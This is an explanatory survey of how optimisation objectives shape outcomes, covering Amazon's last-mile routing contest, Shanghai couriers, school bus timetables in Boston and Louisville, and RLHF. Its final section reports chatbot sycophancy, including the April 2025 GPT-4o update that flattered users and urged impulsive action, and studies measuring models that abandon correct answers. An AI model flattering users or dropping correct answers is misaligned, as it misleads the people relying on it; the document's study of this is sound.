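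Amazon rated 2,718 of the routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. The ratings took account of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, but Amazon did not disclose how it combined them. The organisers then tested the entries on about 3,050 further routes, all of high quality. (Published counts range from 3,050 to 3,072.)

The score compared a predicted route with the driver's:

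score = SD × ERPₙₒᵣₘ / ERPₑ

SD measures how much the two orders differ, using only the stops' positions in each order. ERPₙₒᵣₘ is the sum of the edits needed to turn one order into the other, each weighted by travel time, and ERPₑ is the number of edits. Dividing ERPₙₒᵣₘ by ERPₑ gives the average size of an edit, so swapping two neighbouring houses adds little to the score and moving a stop across town adds much more. A perfect match scores 0.

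In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) calculated what different kinds of route would score on the 1,107 training routes with a high rating and no undelivered packages. The fourth row of the table comes from JPT Optimization's *Amazon Zone Sticker*, an informal account by the same team.

| Route | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.915 |
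| Quickest possible | 181 min | 0.070 |
| Quickest that finishes each zone before starting the next | 187 min | 0.049 |
| Quickest that also visits the zones in the driver's order | 195 min | 0.005 |
| The driver's own | 204 min | 0 |

The drivers' routes took 23 minutes (12.9%) longer than the quickest ones. Almost nine of those minutes came from finer choices, such as the order of houses within a zone. Knowledge about parking, or about which doors a driver can reach on foot from one spot, would mostly affect these choices. Yet a program that got the zones right but all of these choices wrong would score 0.005, far better than any contestant. The contest therefore gave teams little reason to learn the kind of knowledge Amazon had described.

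### How the winners turned habits into rules

Amazon had hoped that machine learning would outperform traditional optimisation, but Cook, Held and Helsgaun, who specialise in traditional optimisation, won the $100,000 first prize with a score of 0.0248. Their paper, *Just Passing Through*, reports that a team from MIT came second with 0.0353 and a team from Montreal and New South Wales third with 0.0391. MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams* reports that 229 teams formed and 48 qualified for the final round.

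Like the first UPS program, the winners' program uses local search. At each step it removes three or four links between stops and reconnects the pieces differently. If T is the current route and T′ the altered one, it accepts the change only when

length(T′) < length(T) and penalty(T′) ≤ penalty(T)

where the penalty counts broken rules. After many such searches, it keeps the route with the lowest value of 1,500 × penalty + length. If length is in seconds, as in Amazon's data, breaking even a minor rule counts as much as 25 minutes of driving.

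The team found the rules by studying the recorded routes. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting another, so the first rule kept each zone's stops together. To order the zones, the program looked up the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with the new one, giving extra weight to highly rated routes. If that driver had visited zone X before zone Y, the new route should too. These two rules brought the score on the 1,107 routes down to 0.033.

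The remaining rules came from the zone labels. One driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. The number before the final letter rises through the D zones and falls through the C zones, as if the driver were going up one column of a grid and down the next. Grouping zones with similar labels brought the score to 0.027, and making the numbers rise and fall in this way brought it to 0.020. None of the rules involves a street or a parking place. The data seldom included the same house twice, so the team could not have learned much about individual stops.

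### Learning the order of zones automatically

In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), Wu, Song and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tried to avoid writing rules by hand. They treated a route as a sequence of zone labels and trained a model to estimate the probability of each possible next zone, given the zones before it. For example, after C-17.3D, C-17.2D, C-17.1D and C-17.1E, the model estimates how likely C-17.2E is to come next.

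Always picking the most probable next zone can make the end of the route poor. The program therefore tries each remaining zone, completes the route from there by picking the most probable zone at every step, and adds up the probabilities. It moves to the zone with the highest total, then repeats this. A conventional route planner orders the houses within each zone. Training took less than four seconds, and the method scored 0.0374. Wu and colleagues argued that it could adapt to new patterns without anyone having to study them first.

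Inverse optimisation takes a different approach. Ordinary optimisation starts with costs and looks for the best route, whereas inverse optimisation starts with the routes people chose and looks for costs that would make those routes the best. Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, most of whom work at Delft University of Technology, assumed that a driver minimises

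Σ (θᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ marks the links a driver uses, as in the UPS objective, but between zones instead of stops. The method learns the costs θᵢⱼ from the data, while researchers can use Mᵢⱼ to add penalties of their own.

Suppose a driver visits zones in the order A, B, C, which takes 30 minutes, when A, C, B would take 26. If the links between zones are weighted only by travel time, her route's total is four minutes higher than the computed route's. The method raises the weight of links that only the computed route uses and lowers the weight of links that only hers uses. It repeats this over all the routes until the drivers' choices have total weights as close as possible to the lowest. The link from A to C gets a higher weight whether she avoided it because parking there is difficult, because of how someone loaded the van, or by mistake, and the method has no way to distinguish these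 reasons.

A general version of the method scored 0.0535 without hand-written penalties. The Delft researchers added penalties for leaving a group of zones with similar labels and for jumping between very different labels. With these penalties, a version tailored to routing scored 0.0302. The penalties were much larger than the distances used as starting values for the learned costs, so they largely determined the broad order of the zones, and the learned costs determined the rest.

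Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, estimated from data how strongly drivers followed each candidate rule. Their program scored 0.063 using distance alone. Learning either the rules or the costs between zones lowered the score to 0.057, and learning both lowered it to 0.053. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between groups of zones more often than the drivers did.

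| Method | Source of the zone order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Hand-written rules and a similar past route | 0.0248 |
| Scroccaro and colleagues, tailored | Learned costs and hand-written penalties | 0.0302 |
| Second-placed team | Travel times adjusted to fit observed patterns | 0.0353 |
| Wu and colleagues | Learned probabilities | 0.0374 |
| Third-placed team | Travel times adjusted to fit observed patterns | 0.0391 |
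| Holani and colleagues | Learned costs and learned weights on rules | 0.053 |
| Scroccaro and colleagues, general | Learned costs only | 0.0535 |

Only the three prize-winning scores come from the contest. The two best methods relied on people noticing patterns in the labels, which raises the question of where those patterns came from.

### Whose knowledge is in the routes?

Amazon assigned the zone labels and seems to have used them to load the vans. JPT Optimization found photographs, posted online by drivers, of depot lists that match each zone label to a bag with a colour and a number. The team guessed that each bag holds the packages for one zone. If so, a driver who finishes a zone before moving on can empty its bag, fold it and put it out of the way. On one route near Seattle, the quickest order left a zone for a single stop in a neighbouring zone and then came back, while the driver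 kept the zone's stops together.

Keeping zones together helps the driver, who can then work through one bag at a time. An objective that counts only travel time leaves out this convenience, much as the first UPS program did not account for where packages sat on the shelves. But if the order of the zones reflects Amazon's loading plan, the company did not need thousands of recorded routes to learn that order.

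An observation by Wu and colleagues also suggests that the pattern does not come from drivers' local knowledge. The same zone label can refer to places about four degrees of longitude apart on different routes, roughly the east-west distance between Los Angeles and Seattle. Training separate models for different locations made little difference to the score. Knowing where to park in Los Angeles would not help a driver in Seattle, so a pattern that works equally well in both cities probably comes from Amazon's system for labelling zones.

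Cook and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to say how far their program had recovered drivers' behaviour and how far Amazon's planning process. To find out, they would have needed the routes that Amazon proposed to the drivers. The differences between those routes and the ones the drivers took would be much better evidence of what the planning software had missed.

Even a perfect match with a driver's route would not show that anyone was satisfied with it. Drivers on the 1,107 routes missed 647 delivery-time targets, according to estimates in the data. When Cook and colleagues added the targets to their best set of rules, the score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215. The contest penalised the attempt to deliver on time because it made the program's routes less like the drivers'. Amazon's quality ratings offer some protection against copying bad routes, since they took customer satisfaction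 into account. But they apply to whole routes, so a highly rated route can still contain late deliveries and pointless detours.

### Evidence from Shanghai

Copying couriers makes sense only if they have good reasons for the order they choose. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, tested this on 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai by couriers for the logistics company Cainiao. They did not know what directions, if any, the couriers had seen, so they trained a model to predict travel times and used it to find the quickest order for each of 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops. After every delivery, they recalculated the best next stop.

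Couriers went to that stop 47% of the time. The share was 65% when two packages were left, but below 30% when 14 or more were left. They strongly preferred nearby stops, even when visiting them first made the rest of the route longer. This seems to reflect the difficulty of planning a long route in one's head more than special knowledge of the area. The median route's predicted travel time was 54% longer than that of the quickest plan.

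Some increase was almost inevitable, because the study compared each route with the quickest one according to the same predictions. About 6% of routes still matched or beat the plan, which was possible because predicted traffic changed during the day. The size of the increase is more informative but uncertain, since nobody drove the computed routes. Couriers took a median of 51% longer than predicted on the routes they chose. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul see this as a sign that couriers were not avoiding traffic that the model had missed. It could also mean that the model's predictions were too optimistic.

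Departures from the plan appear to have slowed inexperienced couriers more, but the difference is concentrated in a small number of routes. For couriers who had worked 11 days or fewer, the predicted time averaged 2.25 times that of the quickest plan, compared with 1.83 times for the others. The medians were almost identical, at 1.55 and 1.54. In the worst 1% of each group's routes, the ratio was at least 8.6 for inexperienced couriers and at least 4.4 for experienced ones. This supports Amazon's decision to learn from experienced drivers and to rate their routes, because a program that copied every courier would also copy the worst detours.

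The study measured only time. It notes that a courier may avoid a school street in the morning or visit an office when someone is there to sign, but its data included nothing about customers or the contents of packages. Some of the time that seemed wasted may therefore have served a purpose. The paper suggests showing couriers only two or three possible next stops, including the best one. That would help couriers who struggle to plan ahead, but it could also hide a stop that a courier has good reason to visit first.

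### From recorded routes to the road

Deutsche Post, the German mail and parcel company, has worked on a similar idea. Deutsche Post DHL's *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, a conference talk, describes couriers who know where to park, when to call on certain businesses, and which neighbours will take a package when the recipient is out. The company considered this knowledge "almost impossible to collect and maintain", so its algorithm learns from past tours and combines what it learns with conventional optimisation. Deutsche Post DHL (2020) listed the project among its three core efforts in operations research, and Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues (2023) later described the approach in a journal article, *Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning*.

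The road is a harder test of the Amazon methods than recorded routes are, because drivers can react to a plan. A useful trial would give the same drivers learned routes on some days and the company's usual routes on others, then compare working time, late deliveries, and drivers' and customers' opinions of each. Counting how often drivers followed the learned routes would not be enough, because drivers may follow a route out of familiarity even if it makes their customers wait.

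## School buses in Boston and Louisville

School districts plan routes much as delivery companies do, but a school bus timetable also determines when children get up and when somebody has to be free to collect them. In Boston in 2017, families objected so strongly to new school hours set by an algorithm that the superintendent withdrew them before they took effect. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023, the district ran new bus routes for one day and then closed its schools for more than a week.

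### How start times save buses

A school bus can serve two schools in one morning if the second opens late enough. If two schools each need two morning routes, the district needs four buses when they open at the same time, but only two when one opens 45 minutes before the other. Districts therefore spread opening times across the morning, which leaves some schools with hours that few families want.

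Boston Public Schools launched a national competition in the winter of 2016 to find a better way to build its bus routes. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor of operations research at MIT, and two MIT doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their program assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and allocates buses to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, it led to a 7% cut in the fleet in the summer of 2017.

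That came to about 50 buses and saved up to $5 million a year. This part of the project worked. School hours stayed the same, and transport officials checked and adjusted the routes before using them, as Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*.

### The start-time objective

The team then turned to the school hours themselves. Let xᵢₜ be 1 if school i opens at time t and 0 otherwise, with exactly one time for each school. In simplified notation, the method that the three researchers published in 2019 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* minimises

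Σ aᵢₜxᵢₜ + Σ bᵢₜⱼᵤxᵢₜxⱼᵤ

The first sum covers whatever depends on one school's hours alone. The penalty aᵢₜ can be large if a high school opens before 8, because teenagers tend to fall asleep late, or if an elementary school lets children out after 4, when it is getting dark in winter. The second sum covers pairs of schools. The cost bᵢₜⱼᵤ is low if a bus can finish at school i, which opens at t, in time to serve school j, which opens at u. This sum estimates transport costs, because building full routes for every possible timetable would take too long.

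Joi Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, lists the aims as sleep for high school students, getting younger children home before dark, support for special needs, lower costs and greater equity. None of these aims depends on a school's current start time.

An invented district with two schools shows why that matters. The high school has 500 students and the elementary school has 300. Each needs ten buses, and the same bus can serve both if they open at least an hour apart. The last column gives the number of students multiplied by the number of hours their school's opening time moves.

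| High school opens | Elementary opens | Buses | High school students starting before 8 | Young children out after 4 | Student-hours of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:15 (now) | 9:30 (now) | 10 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 0 | 300 | 625 |
| 8:30 | 8:30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 925 |
| 8:30 | 7:15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,300 |

If the objective counts only buses, early high school starts and late elementary finishes, the bottom row scores best whatever weights the district chooses, because no other row beats it on any of the three. It also moves families the furthest.

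Boston's plan would change the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, or 84%, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). The share of high schools opening after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%. In exchange, many elementary schools would open early, some at 7:15. Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later.

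### What families said was missing

The new hours came out on a Thursday night in December 2017, nine months before they were due to take effect. By Sunday morning, more than 4,500 people had signed a petition against them.

The most common complaint was that the new times conflicted with parents' work hours. The Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer whose wife also worked, told WBUR that his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school, and that after-school care could cost parents thousands of dollars. The parents' group QUEST circulated an estimate by Johannah Haney, a Boston mother, that care for two children from 3:25 to 6 p.m. cost over $700 a month at one YMCA. That is a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line, and an earlier finish would require more hours of care.

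Families with children at several schools faced up to three bus schedules and a 90-minute morning routine. High school students would finish too late for jobs or sports, and their coaches, who had day jobs, could not simply move practice. Some older students also looked after younger siblings.

A different complaint came from the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students from kindergarten to grade 12. Its opening time would move from 8:30 to 7:15. Lucy Karp, aged three, had a feeding tube and a history of lung disease, and her family needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. The district had considered such needs, because it had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. Either the plan gave those needs too little weight, or nobody checked whether the exceptions had reached the schools they were meant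 for.

### The cost of change

Much of the anger concerned how far the hours moved. Families choose jobs, childcare and sometimes a school to fit existing hours. A new timetable can therefore leave them worse off even if they would have preferred it when starting from scratch. An objective can include this cost by adding a term such as

Σ nᵢh(|tᵢ − tᵢ⁰|)

where nᵢ is the number of students at school i, tᵢ⁰ is its present opening time, tᵢ is the new one, and h is the cost to a student's family of a move of that size.

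The choice of h affects which schools have to move. Squaring the minutes, as Crites and Barto did with elevator waits, would make moving one school by 135 minutes count three times as much as moving three equally large schools by 45, so the program would tend to avoid large changes like the one at Mendell. A flat penalty for any move would instead favour moving as few schools as possible.

Some of the complaints would need a separate term in the objective. The disruption of a schedule change ends once families have adjusted, but a school day that ends at 1:55 leaves working parents needing afternoon childcare every year, including parents who never knew the old hours. Maggie Mancuso, a Henderson mother who welcomed the plan, expected things to fall into place within a year, which seems more likely for bedtimes than for childcare bills.

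The Boston team may have given stability some weight. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that the team could have re-run the program with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at different schools. Ito thinks the team could have added limits on extreme cases, such as school days that end at 1:30. Either way, the plan badly underestimated how disruptive the change would be. Superintendent Tommy Chang admitted this on 22 December, about two weeks after the school committee had unanimously approved the change. His letter to families, reported in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), said the shifts had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

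### Was the old schedule any fairer?

On the day Chang withdrew the plan, the Boston Globe published an article in which Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts told readers not to blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. A later Globe report, *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), agreed that the program had done all the city could reasonably ask, and that people had made the final decision.

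Ito had supported the protesters until he met the MIT team. The researchers told him that the old hours were unfair, mostly to lower-income families, and showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up about 15% of the school population. Goodman's figures support the claim about the old hours. Under those hours, 39% of white students had an opening time between 8 and 9, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common time. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have had an opening time in that range. A penalty for changing opening times would have protected whoever already had the good hours, and Goodman accepts that more stability would have meant less equity.

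However, the photograph is weak evidence of who opposed the plan. The Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups that represent minority and immigrant families also objected, in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*. They calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start school before 8 or after 9. The 54% figure can also be correct, because it covers all grades and high school students gained many of the start times between 8 and 9.

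The groups also rejected the district's way of measuring fairness. Parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so the same early finish is harder on them. Minnesota's ramp meters had spread waiting unevenly. Boston's plan spread the changes evenly, but some families were less able to cope with them. Equity was among the plan's aims, so the objection was that the plan measured it badly, not that it left it out. After the withdrawal, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee still supported later high school hours. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, they asked for a fuller assessment of equity and for consultation that was not "an afterthought".

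The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 meetings and other outreach, and those who answered a survey overwhelmingly preferred to start between 8 and 8:30. But Goodman found that the consultation had not explained how the shifts would affect students' schedules, and families had no chance to try out the model. When the hours appeared, the district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to reconsider any school's hours.

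### A second attempt in San Francisco

When San Francisco asked for help in December 2020, Delarue and Martin generated a few thousand "good enough" timetables. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs than in Boston, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. Officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see which options were left. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, reports that the new hours saved nearly $5.5 million a year and that a survey a year later suggested most elementary parents and staff approved.

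San Francisco also had an easier task. A state law required later hours for older students, and schools had moved online during the pandemic, which had already disrupted the routines that a new timetable would have broken. The survey therefore can't show how much of the effect was due to the spreadsheet and how much to good timing.

Some models have since included the disruption caused by changing school hours. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) uses a small version of the San Francisco problem in which minimising changes from the current hours is one of the two main objectives. Language models played principals and parents, who described their wishes in ordinary words to an optimising program. The program found the best timetable for them in 65% of cases when they could talk at length, but in only 17% after a single exchange. The simulated parents had fixed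 preferences, so the experiment does not cover real parents who discover what they object to only when they see their own school's new hours.

### The plan for Louisville

The Boston and Louisville projects had people in common. In 2021, the Louisville district, Jefferson County Public Schools (JCPS), hired AlphaRoute, a company that Bertsimas co-founded. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, had been chief operating officer of Boston's schools. According to the software company JuliaHub, Delarue and Martin also co-founded the company. These connections don't show that Louisville's routes came from the same program Boston had used.

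JCPS was short of drivers and wanted AlphaRoute to plan school hours and bus routes together. According to Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *AI bus route fail* (2023), the district went from 730 routes to 600. Unless the new routes were more efficient, each would have to do about 22% more work. On the same day, JCPS introduced a new system of school choice. Current students could stay at their schools under the old boundaries while new students followed different ones, so buses had to serve both. Staff estimated that school choice alone would have required 100 extra routes.

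The most detailed account is an audit that JCPS commissioned, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. It reproduces the spreadsheet in which AlphaRoute asked the district for its objectives and limits. JCPS listed its primary objective as greater efficiency "in order to improve student experience", with later hours for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note beside this mentions fewer buses and changes to school hours, but not crowding or ride length, which became limits instead. A limit doesn't distinguish between routes that meet it, so a 65-minute ride was as acceptable as a 20-minute one.

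AlphaRoute also tightened the timing in one of the planning scenarios:

| Assumption | JCPS's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15–20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
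| Longest ride | 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

A run with 15 stops and 45 students gets 22.5 minutes for stopping and loading under the district's figures and about 11 under AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses were right, a bus with three such runs and no time to spare would finish about 34 minutes late. Drivers had previously made two runs each morning and afternoon, or three if they also served an early childhood school. By January 2024, 69% of buses were making at least three runs in the morning, and 57% were making at least four in the afternoon.

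The plan was more cautious about seats. AlphaRoute limited each bus to 60 middle school students or 55 high school students, below the 66 that JCPS would allow. It did not ask about overbooking, although many students with a place on a bus never ride it. Prismatic mentions another district that assigns up to 150 high school students to one run because only a fraction turn up. Counting likely riders instead of everyone with a place could have saved buses without cutting the time at each stop.

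Letting a child's morning and afternoon buses differ saved more. AlphaRoute told the auditors, without giving evidence, that matching them takes 10% more buses. Prismatic estimated that on the first day more than 80% of routes did not match between morning and afternoon. Families, school staff and drivers therefore lost much of the kind of regularity that the UPS team had worked to restore to its delivery routes.

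### 9 August 2023

AlphaRoute delivered what Prismatic calls the final routes on about 17 July, just over three weeks before school opened. Transport staff and principals soon noticed that the plan left out some students, scheduled many buses to reach school late, and gave some buses no afternoon schedule. The district went ahead with it anyway. On the first day, buses failed to collect some children in the morning and brought others home at nearly 10 p.m. JCPS closed its schools to rework the plan, and students missed more than a week of classes before returning in stages.

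The tight timetable is the best-supported cause. Any delay on a bus's first run carries over to the next, and JCPS had used up the spare time that could have absorbed it. "We do not have room for error now," Superintendent Marty Pollio said. Prismatic surveyed principals about four months later, when any first-day confusion should have passed. At schools opening by 8:10, 56% of principals said the last morning bus arrived before the bell, compared with 3% at schools opening from 8:40 to 9:30 and none at schools opening later. Late delivery of the plan cannot explain that pattern, although the continuing shortage of drivers may have contributed.

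The plan arrived too late to leave enough time for corrections, and AlphaRoute and JCPS disagree about who caused the delay. Hanlon told LPM News that AlphaRoute had delivered a complete solution in May and that JCPS then asked for another, based on new data. Emails show that the district sent data for the "final scenario" on 13 June. Prismatic's figures show that JCPS approved more than 6,000 school choice applications in July and August, so even a plan finished on time would have needed many changes.

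A similar dispute concerns some 5,000 stops that JCPS staff added after receiving the routes. Pollio and AlphaRoute blamed staff for not allowing enough time for the extra stops. Spread evenly over 600 routes, there would be about eight per route. At 30 to 60 seconds each, they would add four to eight minutes, not counting detours. Prismatic concluded that staff had to add the stops because AlphaRoute had overlooked thousands of students, including nearly everyone at two schools. Hanlon called this "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

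Hanlon also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because it advises other districts on school hours and routes. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that her company sells neither algorithms nor routing software and had disclosed its advisory work when it bid. That work is a reason for caution about the disputed findings, but the timing assumptions come from AlphaRoute's own notes in the spreadsheet.

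Local checks could have caught many of the faults, whoever was responsible for them. JCPS left its transport department out of the planning, even though state auditors had told it in 2020 to involve the department in decisions about school choice. It also dropped a plan to start with a few schools in August 2022 and instead changed everything at once a year later. Two Ohio cities had already had problems with AlphaRoute's work in 2022. Cincinnati had to redo its routes and inspect every stop, and Columbus went back to its old software because it could not adjust routes quickly enough with AlphaRoute's.

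Human judgement did not guarantee a good plan either. The district itself put the question marks in the table, and Prismatic took them as a sign that whoever filled in the spreadsheet did not know the figures JCPS was using. Few staff had kept notes on why they made their decisions. Experienced dispatchers might have supplied better numbers, but the people giving AlphaRoute its instructions were partly guessing.

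### Two different repairs

Louisville's plan omitted some values. A bus that arrives five minutes before the bell can be on time and still make children miss school breakfast, which some of them depend on. Aaron Schecter, who studies information systems at the University of Georgia and had not examined AlphaRoute's software, told Loller and colleagues that a long walk to the stop can be legal even if no parent would want a child to make it at 6 a.m.

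But Louisville's plan failed mainly because it could not meet its own objective. JCPS had asked for buses that arrived on time, and the planners believed that these would. More realistic stop times and a trial at a few schools would have exposed the problem. Those steps would not have satisfied Boston's parents, who objected to the new hours whether or not the buses ran on time. Boston needed to find out how the change would burden families, and to get their agreement to the trade-offs. Louisville also did too little to get consent, since its school board heard little about trade-offs before it approved the new hours. It is unknown whether Boston's buses could have kept to their timetable.

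Boston kept working with the MIT researchers on transport after it shelved the new hours, according to K-12 Dive. By August 2023 it had no relationship with AlphaRoute, and a spokesman told Loller and colleagues that it had only ever made limited use of routing software.

In Louisville, the new chief operations officer, Rob Fulk, said the transport department now took part in every discussion. In early 2024, JCPS staff proposed ending bus service to magnet and traditional schools, which draw students from across the district. Residents objected that families who could not afford their own transport would lose access to those schools. Prieto argued that better routing could reduce the delays without cutting service. Fulk replied that his staff had trimmed about as much as they could, and called her claim that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false".

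## Chatbots and social feeds tuned to user reactions

Most of the objectives in the earlier cases counted things like minutes, miles or buses, and designers heard people's opinions only later, as complaints. Companies that run chatbots and social feeds can include opinions in the objective itself, because their software records how users react to answers and posts. Anything a user cares about could affect whether she likes the result, but she often reacts within seconds, so her reaction still omits whatever she would notice or decide only later.

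### How judgements become a reward

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers to instructions. Next they collect human judgements, often by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score r(y) that fits these choices. The usual assumption is that

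P(people choose A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more predictable choice.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which acts as a reference policy. If β is the strength of that penalty and π₀(y) is how often the fine-tuned model gives answer y, the best policy gives that answer with a probability proportional to

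π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β)

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats it as an "exponential tilting" of the original model's answers.

The tilting can turn raters' mild preference into something the chatbot does almost every time. Suppose a user asks about putting her savings into a friend's restaurant. The fine-tuned model is equally likely to list the risks or to praise the plan, and 60% of raters prefer the praise. The reward model then scores praise about 0.41 higher. The chatbot praises the plan 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1.

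Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) traces it to the question raters answer. Responses that agree with the user tend to seem better, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can fix this. That is probably true of more of the same data, but developers can also collect different data, for instance by asking experts to compare agreeable wrong answers with blunt correct ones.

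A single score also hides the reason for a bad rating. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, points out that people may dislike one answer because it is false and another because it interrupts the conversation. If both reactions lower the same score, training may teach a model to sound smooth and confident instead of making fewer mistakes. Parris proposes a separate score for each kind of fault, but has not tested the idea.

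### The GPT-4o update

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations,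 and included fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen even if no one removes a term from the objective. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. The flattering answer scores higher overall once the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the primary one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a test that removed one change at a time.

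Before the launch, the company had the following evidence:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Live trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
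| Test for sycophancy | – | None in the launch process |

The live trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied on user feedback. If a model trained on thumbs-up ratings gets more of them, the training has worked, but the increase doesn't measure anything the ratings leave out.

The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. OpenAI relied on their judgement and taste to catch problems that the metrics did not measure. But they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had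 been "hinting at something important".

This is the clearest case in this reference of measurements taking priority over informal judgement. Still, the decision was not absurd. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common, that they can be very hard to diagnose, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. A company that cancelled a launch whenever someone felt uneasy would probably lose some good updates, though OpenAI has not said how often its testers' earlier doubts proved unfounded.

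By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Training probably gave the value too little weight, because the update diluted a signal that had been restraining sycophancy. The launch tests left sycophancy out altogether. OpenAI promised to add tests for it, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when live trials look good.

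### How much do users' preferences explain?

OpenAI's explanation fits a common view that sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence for this view is mostly observational and does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training method.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured how often it echoed the user's stated opinion, and a third how often its advice protected the user's self-image, for example by avoiding direct guidance. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

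| Stage of training | Abandons a correct answer | Echoes the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After preference training | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Final model | 52% | 93% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest single rise after fine-tuning was almost 12 points and came when one model was trained on tasks with checkable answers.

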